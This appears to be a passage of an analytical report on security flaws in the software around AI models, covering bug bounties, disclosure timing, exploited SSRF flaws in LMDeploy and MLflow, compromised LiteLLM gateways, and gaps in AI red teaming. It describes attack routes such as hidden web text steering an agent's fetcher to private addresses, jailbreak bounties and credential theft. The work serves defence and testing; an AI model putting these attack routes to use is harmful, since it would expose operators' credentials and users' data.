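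According to SecurityWeek, the token could have given Krut access to the cloud infrastructure that ChatGPT runs on. The article doesn't list the token's permissions, which would determine how much access it gave. Bounty hunters often can't find this out without breaking the rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. A published report can therefore show that a flaw was real without showing how much damage an attacker could have done.

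### What the payouts show

SecurityWeek could not establish whether OpenAI paid Krut. OpenAI began offering up to $100,000 for critical vulnerabilities in May 2025, but its average payout over the three months before the article was less than $800. The highest publicly listed reward since May was $5,000.

The maximum reward probably didn't apply to Krut's flaw, since OpenAI rated it high, not critical. The average reward is hard to interpret because it depends on which flaws people report. It could be low because most reports concern minor flaws, or because OpenAI pays little for serious ones. Telling these apart would require the severity of each report and any rewards missing from the public list.

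The figures suggest that a bounty hunter shouldn't expect anything near $100,000. This could affect how many skilled people look for flaws in OpenAI's link fetchers, but the payouts alone can't show whether it does.

### Two advisories for Azure OpenAI

On July 2, 2026, Microsoft disclosed an SSRF flaw with a severity score of 9.9 in Azure OpenAI, its hosted cloud service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company had already fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to do anything and that it knew of no exploitation. Microsoft issued the CVE for transparency, following its 2024 promise to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws.

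The advisory does not say which part of the service sent the requests, which check was missing or what an attacker could reach. CIRCL's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), an equally brief record, covers an earlier SSRF flaw in the same service, which Microsoft published in August 2025 with the maximum score of 10. The scores differ because Microsoft assumed that an attacker needed some existing privileges for the 2026 flaw but none for the 2025 one. With so little detail, outsiders can't tell whether the 2026 flaw came from a new mistake or an incomplete fix for the old one.

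Krut's report is more useful than Microsoft's advisories to a developer who wants to avoid the same mistake. For counting flaws, the advisories are more useful because they have CVE numbers, while SecurityWeek gives none for the ChatGPT flaw.

### What the programs accept

OpenAI runs separate bug bounties for security flaws and harmful model behavior. It added the second, the Safety Bug Bounty, to its existing security bounty on March 25, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the new program accepts prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's private data or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time. Flaws that let users exceed their permissions still belong in the security bounty. OpenAI's staff may move a report from one program to the other.

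Some flaws in tools fall under both the safety bounty and the security bounty. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent's tool open a private address, the injection belongs to the safety bounty and the tool's failure to check the address belongs to the security bounty. The report then has to reach both the people who maintain the tool and those who train the model.

The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them privately. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. The new offer is ten times the largest reward on SecurityWeek's 2025 list, which was a payment of $5,000.

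Anthropic's policy, last updated in February 2025, makes a similar division. It covers path traversal, database injection and other web flaws in Anthropic's own systems. It excludes adversarial testing of models and complaints about their answers, and gives a separate email address for reporting jailbreaks and safety concerns.

The policy also excludes denial-of-service attacks, so a small recording that exhausts a server's memory would probably not qualify, and neither would a widely publicized flaw whose patch is less than 30 days old. The 30-day rule is reasonable because hundreds of people might otherwise report the same outdated decoder on the day a flaw is announced, but attackers can exploit the flaw during those 30 days.

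Researchers can report flaws in open-source AI software through huntr. Ma and colleagues examined records for components listed there, and nearly all of the records were unrelated to language models. Bounty hunters on huntr therefore seem to spend most of their time on the surrounding software.

### An attempt on a decoy

In April 2026 someone tried to exploit a flaw in the inference server LMDeploy about half a day after the advisory on the flaw appeared. LMDeploy fetched image links without checking whether they led to private addresses (CVE-2026-33626). The Hacker News (2026) gives a severity score of 7.5 and credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with finding the flaw.

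The security company Sysdig had set up a decoy server running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy to watch for attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. In a single eight-minute session, the attacker looked for the cloud metadata service, databases and an administrative interface. They also tried a function that disconnects machines in an LMDeploy cluster.

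The 12-hour figure depends on the starting point. LMDeploy's maintainers had posted the advisory on their project's page on April 18, about three and a half days before the attempt. Sysdig leaves that period out because such pages are hard to search and people have to monitor each project separately, though anyone monitoring LMDeploy would have had the extra time.

The attempt is good evidence that attackers read advisories for fairly obscure AI software, since LMDeploy is much less popular than vLLM. It does not show that any operator lost data, because the decoy had no customers, the requests came from one address, and CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The Hacker News described the flaw as under "active exploitation in the wild", which a reader could easily take to mean that attackers had stolen data from real companies. Sysdig sells products that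 detect such attacks, so it has a reason to stress how fast they come.

The two accounts differ on which versions are vulnerable. The Hacker News lists 0.12.0 and earlier, while Sysdig says the fix came in 0.12.3. Anyone running 0.12.1 or 0.12.2 should probably assume it is vulnerable.

### Attacks on real servers

Better evidence exists for MLflow, a platform that developers use to manage and deploy models. MLflow can notify another program of a change by sending a request to a user-supplied address. Version 3.10.0 added a check on these addresses, but MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) explains that the check covered only the original address and not the destination of a redirect. An outsider without a login could therefore reach internal services and read their replies. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, has a severity score of 9.3, and the developers fixed it in version 3.15.0.

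The security company watchTowr said attackers were using the flaw to steal cloud credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. It said the attacks began within hours of the CVE's assignment. "Assignment" here presumably means the record's publication on August 17, 2026, because GitHub had reserved the number four weeks earlier.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on August 19, which is stronger evidence of real attacks than an attempt on a decoy. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) also lists public exploit code, which shows only that an attack is possible. Neither CISA's listing nor SecurityWeek gives the number of victims.

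Microsoft (2026) found that an attacker on a compromised LiteLLM gateway collected the keys to outside model providers, LiteLLM's own master key and the details needed to connect to its database. The attacker then used those details to copy more keys from the database. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and left a way back in.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker got in through the exposed gateway. It considers the intrusion consistent with the exploitation of known flaws, including CVE-2026-42271, a command execution flaw in the functions that LiteLLM uses to test MCP servers over STDIO. OX Security had warned about this use of STDIO in April.

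The same account describes an attack on RAGFlow, a platform that retrieves documents for a model to use. The attacker altered the program to capture new provider keys as customers entered them. Several days before the attacker ran any code, the server had contacted an outside address in what looked like a test for SSRF. An alarm on unusual outbound requests might have given the operator time to respond. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw let the attacker run code.

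Microsoft also investigated a break-in to a system running Kestra, a general tool for automating tasks, where the attacker installed cryptocurrency mining software. That case is weak evidence about attacks on AI software in particular. Microsoft does not name the owners of the three systems or estimate how many others attackers have compromised.

Other reports about LiteLLM in 2026 concern different problems. SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) describes attackers who published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index. These could steal credentials even from users whose gateways were behind a firewall. Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly 300 of them accepted a default master key or required no login, which made them easy targets,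 but a scan of this kind doesn't show whether anyone had attacked them.

### How much an advisory should reveal

Sysdig partly blames the speed of the LMDeploy attempt on the advisory, which named the affected file and parameter, explained the cause and quoted the vulnerable code. Nobody had published exploit code at the time, but Sysdig argues that an attacker could give such an advisory to a language model and ask it to write an exploit. This is plausible, though Sysdig could see only the attacker's requests, not how the attacker prepared them.

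Defenders need much of the same information. An operator who can't update immediately needs to know which feature to turn off. A developer who copied code from another project, as SGLang's developers did from vLLM, needs to recognize the mistake in their own files. A vague advisory would also leave operators unsure whether the flaw affects them, and some would presumably guess that it doesn't.

Withholding the details also gains less time if the software is open-source, because the fix is public and an attacker can compare the old code with the new. MONAI Label's fix was visible for more than a month before operators had a release to install, and a vaguer advisory would not have hidden it.

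According to Anthropic, researchers by convention disclose a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. Anthropic's own policy allows it to publish earlier if the details are already public or would help defenders stop ongoing attacks, and later if a patch is unusually hard to install or affects an unusually large number of systems.

For self-hosted software, a maintainer could immediately announce the affected versions, the fix and a temporary workaround, then identify the vulnerable code a few weeks later. Skilled attackers would still study the fix to find the flaw, but operators would lose very little from the delay. This seems better than publishing everything on the first day or saying nothing until every operator has updated, which some never do.

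The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a hosted service. Once Microsoft fixes a flaw in Azure OpenAI, no vulnerable copies remain for attackers to find, so explaining it in detail would do little harm unless other products contain the same mistake. Yet Microsoft's two advisories are far vaguer than those for LMDeploy and MLflow, whose users still had to install an update.

### The share of flaws that attackers use

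Attackers seem to exploit only a small share of published flaws. The French technology site Clubic, citing the security company VulnCheck, reported in November 2026 that the share had stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in the year to November 9, so 1.4% would be about 1,300.

The true share is probably somewhat higher than 1.4%, because nobody can count attacks that go unnoticed. The 1.4% figure is also an average over all kinds of software, including programs that strangers can't reach. An MLflow server on the public internet was at much greater risk than that average, because the flaw needed no login and could give attackers cloud credentials.

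An operator with hundreds of unread advisories could reasonably use the low rate to put off some of them, such as a flaw in an optional feature that is turned off. But a flaw in a link fetcher that accepts requests from anyone can't wait, even if CISA hasn't listed it yet, because the LMDeploy and MLflow attackers needed only hours.

### AI-found flaws and the backlog of repairs

AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give security researchers and software companies access to its models for finding flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard shows the status of its findings in open-source software as of November 2.

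| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The firms had confirmed many other flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Anthropic blames the delay on its limited human capacity to validate findings (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

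*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower number of fixes. It cites Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared both sets of figures and found that the higher count, 629, includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 includes only findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

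The larger number seems the better measure of repairs, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported. Garrity's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is less fair, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Many of the reports were also recent, so some maintainers had probably had only a few weeks to respond. The part of the ledger that VulnCheck counts as public grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November.

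Maintainers also have to work out which reports are right. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, had a much worse experience. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

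The error rate at curl can't be generalized to other projects, and new flaws may be unusually hard to find there. But the reports did place a burden on Stenberg. Cornelißen reports that since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because it was receiving so many. Attackers can now read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

Severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Sorting reports by Claude's rating would put nearly all of them at the top.

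VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, one would expect about six. The difference could mean that these flaws are less useful to attackers, as Garrity suggests, but two is a small number and many of the flaws became public only recently. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though anyone can check its count against the public records.

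Anthropic's dashboard publicly lists several CVEs in software that a model server might depend on, including the image libraries ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR, but none in an inference server. It also lists CVEs in runc and Firecracker, which operators use to isolate programs from one another. An operator who sandboxes an old decoder while waiting for a late fix therefore has to keep the sandbox software up to date too.

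The ledger also gives some indication of how long unfixed flaws stay secret. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Some of the duplicates may be repeated entries, but if many are independent discoveries, attackers with capable models could probably find some of the thousands of reported but unfixed flaws without reading an advisory.

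## Whether AI-specific testing neglects these components

AI red teaming means testing an AI model or product by acting as an attacker or a troublesome user. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, complain that the tools for this work ignore much of the software around the model. One can extend their complaint into an argument that companies neglect that software:

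1. Tests labelled AI-specific mostly examine what a model says and does.
2. Such tests cannot reveal faults in fetchers, decoders and loaders.
3. No other testing covers those parts adequately before release.
4. Companies therefore neglect those parts.

There is a fair amount of evidence about what AI-specific tests examine, but hardly any about what other testing covers.

### What AI red teams examine

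In computer security, red teaming has a fairly settled meaning: people with hacking skills try to break into a particular system. Its meaning in AI is fuzzier, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, says that some people use the term for testing models, with jailbreaks for example, but that most enterprises build applications around other companies' models and so need testers to assess mainly the application.

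Van Tuyl is a vice president at the security company SpecterOps. Companies that, unlike his clients, haven't hired a security company may test much less of their applications.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that the company set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine learning models. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security. As Microsoft put language models into more products, the team increasingly tested for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. By October 2024 it had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

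The team still tests for ordinary security problems, including data theft, leaked credentials and remote code execution. Tori Westerhoff, who leads its operations, said in August 2025 that "a lot of it is traditional security", according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail. Four concern a model's behaviour: a jailbreak, an automated scam, replies to a distressed user, and gender bias in generated pictures. The fifth concerns the outdated copy of FFmpeg. They chose the cases to illustrate their lessons, so the one-in-five share does not show how much of the team's work concerns ordinary software.

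They also write that many discussions of generative AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities. They give no count, and testers may still check for flaws that people rarely discuss. But they know the field well, and they warn that a red team will probably miss important flaws if it ignores the databases, input filters and cloud resources around a model.

The claim that AI-specific testing neglects these components fits published research better than it fits Microsoft's own work. Sinha and colleagues compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional red teaming. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, which none of the conventional papers reported. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

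The labels probably exaggerate this split. A paper usually counts as AI red teaming because it attacks a model. Researchers also publish what is new, and few journals would want a paper about finding an outdated copy of FFmpeg. A company's red team may do plenty of work that a sample of papers would miss.

### The scope of tools and guides

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source program that automates attacks on AI systems. *PyRIT Scanner* lists the program's ready-made tests, which include tests for content harms, psychosocial harms, jailbreaks, leakage, scams and text in unusual encodings. None of the listed tests is named for a fetcher, decoder or file store.

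Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT can reach these components if someone extends it. According to *Python Risk Identification Tool*, PyRIT can send input to any HTTP address or operate a web application through a browser, and users can write their own scoring rules. A tester could submit a file through the same form that customers use, but would have to write a check for how the software behind the form handled it.

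*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, assesses how well PyRIT tests agents and covers threats such as memory poisoning, goal manipulation and tool misuse. Tool misuse is the closest of these to the flaws in tool servers, although an agent can misuse a tool whose code has no flaw.

Another open-source tool, garak, sends prompts to a model and checks each response for a particular failure. One of its probes instead checks the model's files and flags pickle and executable files. According to garak's documentation, this probe is off by default and doesn't work with every type of target. It could warn an operator about a risky format, but many pickle files are harmless.

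Some of garak's probes have names that suggest they test ordinary software. One is named for SQL injection, in which outside text becomes part of a database command. According to NVIDIA's *Probe Reference*, it tries to make the target repeat such a command. A model that does so might pass the command to a database, but this probe doesn't examine the software that determines whether the database would run it.

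CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares choosing red-teaming tools to choosing tools for a test of a bank's security. Lockpicks help a tester check the doors, but may arouse suspicion if the tester is trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can give the bank a false sense of security. An operator who runs only garak's default probes could likewise become falsely confident that a decoder is secure.

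Testing guides cover more than the tools do. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four phases, covering the model, its guardrails, the wider system, and its use by people and agents. The checklist for the wider system includes serialization, file paths, library versions and container images. A team that followed the whole guide would look for many of the flaws that recur in the software around models.

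The guide also advises teams to start with basic tools for testing prompts and content filters. It notes that the common tools mostly suit standalone models or web interfaces. A team with little time could easily stop after those basic tests.

The guide's advice on pictures and other media is also mainly about the model's answers. It recommends submitting the same prompt in each format and comparing the responses. This could catch the image jailbreak that Microsoft found, but probably not a memory error in an image decoder.

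NIST bases AI security on ordinary security. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, say that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Their proposed method assumes that an organization already has a security programme with controls and a process for assessing them. The organization then looks for gaps that AI creates, such as weak protection against prompt injection or poisoned data.

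NIST has not finished the detailed guidance. As of October 20, 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project had a draft outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, and still listed generative AI among the proposed uses. The project's new name follows an executive order directing US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

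MITRE publishes two catalogues of attackers' methods: ATT&CK, which covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues used ATLAS methods to describe each of their four cases about model behaviour, but described the FFmpeg case entirely with ATT&CK methods. A team that planned its tests from ATLAS alone might therefore not test for such a flaw. A team can use both catalogues, as Microsoft did.

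Developers of large models also describe their red teaming in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. VentureBeat compared these developers and found that they approach security testing quite differently.

System cards are weak evidence of neglect, because someone may have tested a component that the card doesn't mention, such as a link fetcher. The same model may run behind its developer's chatbot, in a cloud service and in thousands of customers' applications, each with its own fetcher and decoder. A developer can reasonably use the card to describe the model and test the other software separately.

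### What a prompt-based test can observe

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a typical automated test in which one model writes the attacks, the target model responds, and a third model judges the result. If the judge is given only the target's answer, it can miss a serious fault elsewhere in the system.

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot a picture link, and a flaw makes the server contact an internal service. The service's reply isn't a picture, so the chatbot answers that it could not open the file. A link to a deleted picture would produce the same answer. The judge finds nothing harmful in the answer and records a pass.

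A decoder crash can be just as easy to miss. The tester may see only a timeout, which a testing program could misclassify as a network problem. Many operators set their servers to restart automatically, so the next prompt may work normally.

Tests that only send prompts to a model can miss faults in the software around it. A malicious pickle file can run code while the server loads the model, before anyone can send a prompt. And if testers send only text straight to the model, they don't test the code that fetches links or decodes video.

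Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a flaw affecting GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an eavesdropper reconstruct the text of encrypted replies from the lengths of their tokens. A judge reading the answers would not have found the flaw, because it was in how the service transmitted them.

Prompt-based tests can still reveal some of these faults, but only if the evidence reaches the tester and the tester looks for it. For example, a service that previews web pages might include the text of an internal page in its answer. vLLM's error messages contained memory addresses, which a tester could have noticed by reading the errors as well as the model's answers.

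OWASP's *AI security testing* describes a failure that testers may never see. Many assistants search a company's documents and add relevant passages to the model's input. If the search returns a passage the user isn't allowed to read, the search has failed, even if the model declines to use the passage. A tester who relies only on prompts would see just the refusal and might count it as a success. OWASP warns that prompt-only red teaming won't catch many faults in these systems, including faults in the programs that read documents.

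Tests of whole systems can reach these components. OWASP advises testers to send tool calls directly to the software that should check them, bypassing the model, and to submit malformed documents through every route by which the system accepts files. It also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security tests. ToFu tested MCP servers in a similar way.

Testing the real product is a good start because it runs the code that connects the model to everything else. Roman Lutz, an engineer on Microsoft's AI red team, recommends testing through the same web pages that customers use. But a tester also has to check where a flaw would show up. VIPER-MCP's agent missed a real SSRF flaw because it tried only an ordinary public address. In a test environment, a tester could log requests to a harmless internal page to see whether a fetcher had contacted it. A memory-checking tool could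 detect a decoder error that didn't cause a crash.

### Division of labour between security teams

Companies might test a decoder well even if their AI red teams never look at it. Penetration testers try to break into applications, code scanners search for suspicious patterns, and fuzzing and bug bounties can catch what these miss. If other people do this work competently, a red team that concentrates on the model is specializing rather than neglecting the decoder.

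Specialization has advantages, because someone who is good at finding jailbreaks may know little about memory errors in C, and a team that tries to cover both may do neither well. OWASP's *AI security testing* leaves out conventional penetration testing because many other resources already explain it. That is a sensible choice for a guide, but it doesn't mean readers can skip the conventional tests.

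Sinha and colleagues describe an opposing view: AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. On this view, forcing AI red teaming to follow the habits of computer security could hold it back while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software.

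Their reply shows that every route needs testing, but not that one team has to do it all. Sinha and colleagues also point out that components that look safe separately can be dangerous in combination, which is a stronger reason for the teams to work together. vLLM's critical flaw from February 2026 required both an error message that leaked information and a faulty decoder. Separate teams that each examined one of these might have reported only modest problems.

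The other kinds of testing also have limits. Bug bounties for a product usually start after its release, so they can't show that anyone tested it adequately beforehand. Code scanners, like coding agents, can't determine from the code alone which destinations a fetcher should refuse. Fuzzing is well suited to decoders, but years of it failed to find FFmpeg's H.264 flaw. Testing can be adequate even if some flaws remain, because no software would meet a stricter standard.

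### Where each team may rely on the other

NIST's method assumes a working security programme, and OWASP's guide to AI security testing leaves out penetration testing. This works well for a large company with a security team, but a small start-up or a university laboratory might follow only the AI guidance and never do the security work it assumes is already being done.

A large company can also leave these components untested. Suppose its security team tests a chatbot that accepts only text, and the developers add video six months later. The AI red team then checks whether instructions hidden in a video can get past the model's safety training. The security team assumes the red team has covered the new feature, while the red team relies on the web application's earlier security test. Both teams have done what they were asked to do, but neither has tested the video decoder.

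The two groups of specialists seem to have little contact, which makes such misunderstandings more likely. Sinha and colleagues describe communities with separate researchers, conferences and tools. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends using tests of the model to guide tests of the wider system, and vice versa, throughout development, because a technical flaw in either the model or the system can affect the design of the other.

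Open-source software adds more groups that may rely on one another. A fix for FFmpeg, for example, has to pass through OpenCV's and vLLM's maintainers before an operator can install it. The operator may assume a popular project is safe with its default settings. The installed server can still be vulnerable even if everyone in this chain has tested something.

Microsoft's FFmpeg case is evidence both for and against the neglect argument. The AI red team found the flaw, so AI-specific testing did cover a decoder in this case. But tracking library versions is routine work that needs no AI expertise, and it had evidently not caught the old copy of FFmpeg. The red team focuses on products that have not yet shipped, according to Talk Python, so another check might have caught the problem before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say what other tests the product had undergone.

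### Why a long list of CVEs is ambiguous

A project's CVE count doesn't show how well anyone tested it, though a high count can make the project look careless. Suppose the developers of one inference server write 100 flaws into their code and catch 95 in testing before release, while another team writes five and catches none. If researchers later find every remaining flaw, each project gets five CVEs.

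Flaws that developers fix before release normally don't receive CVEs, so CVE records lack the number that would distinguish these projects, which is how many flaws each one fixed before release. CVE totals also depend on how hard people search for flaws after release.

The history of a flaw can be more informative than the total number of flaws. A CVE for a released version shows that pre-release testing either missed the flaw or didn't stop the release. Repeated omissions, such as vLLM's unchecked batch runner and unfiltered error messages, are more worrying. Routine tests of every new downloader and error response would probably have caught them.

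That is decent evidence of a weakness in how vLLM's maintainers tested new features. It is much weaker evidence about the industry, and may partly reflect how openly the maintainers document their mistakes. A company with a closed product could make the same omission five times without outsiders finding out.

### Nobody has measured who tests what

No published survey or audit seems to show how many companies test their fetchers, decoders and loaders before release, or which team does it. The closest evidence is the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, but it counts research papers, not companies. Microsoft's account covers only Microsoft, which has far more security staff than most companies.

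The neglect argument therefore fails as a general claim about companies, because nobody has shown that their other testing is inadequate. It does hold for products that have passed only prompt-based tests, since their operators have little reason to believe that the surrounding software is safe. The number of such products is unknown. They could include a small minority of large commercial chatbots and most of the servers that university groups set up for themselves, but this is a guess.

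An audit could settle much of this by sampling products and listing the components of each. For every component, the auditors would record who tested it before release, by what method, and whether they tested the version the company shipped. The auditors would also need the findings, since a company can run a scanner on everything and ignore the results.

Companies could produce some of this information themselves. OWASP advises testers to decide in advance which parts of a system to cover and to report any untested part as a finding. A red team examining a video chatbot might then report that it had tested the model's answers and tool calls but not the decoder, so the security team would know that the decoder still needed testing.
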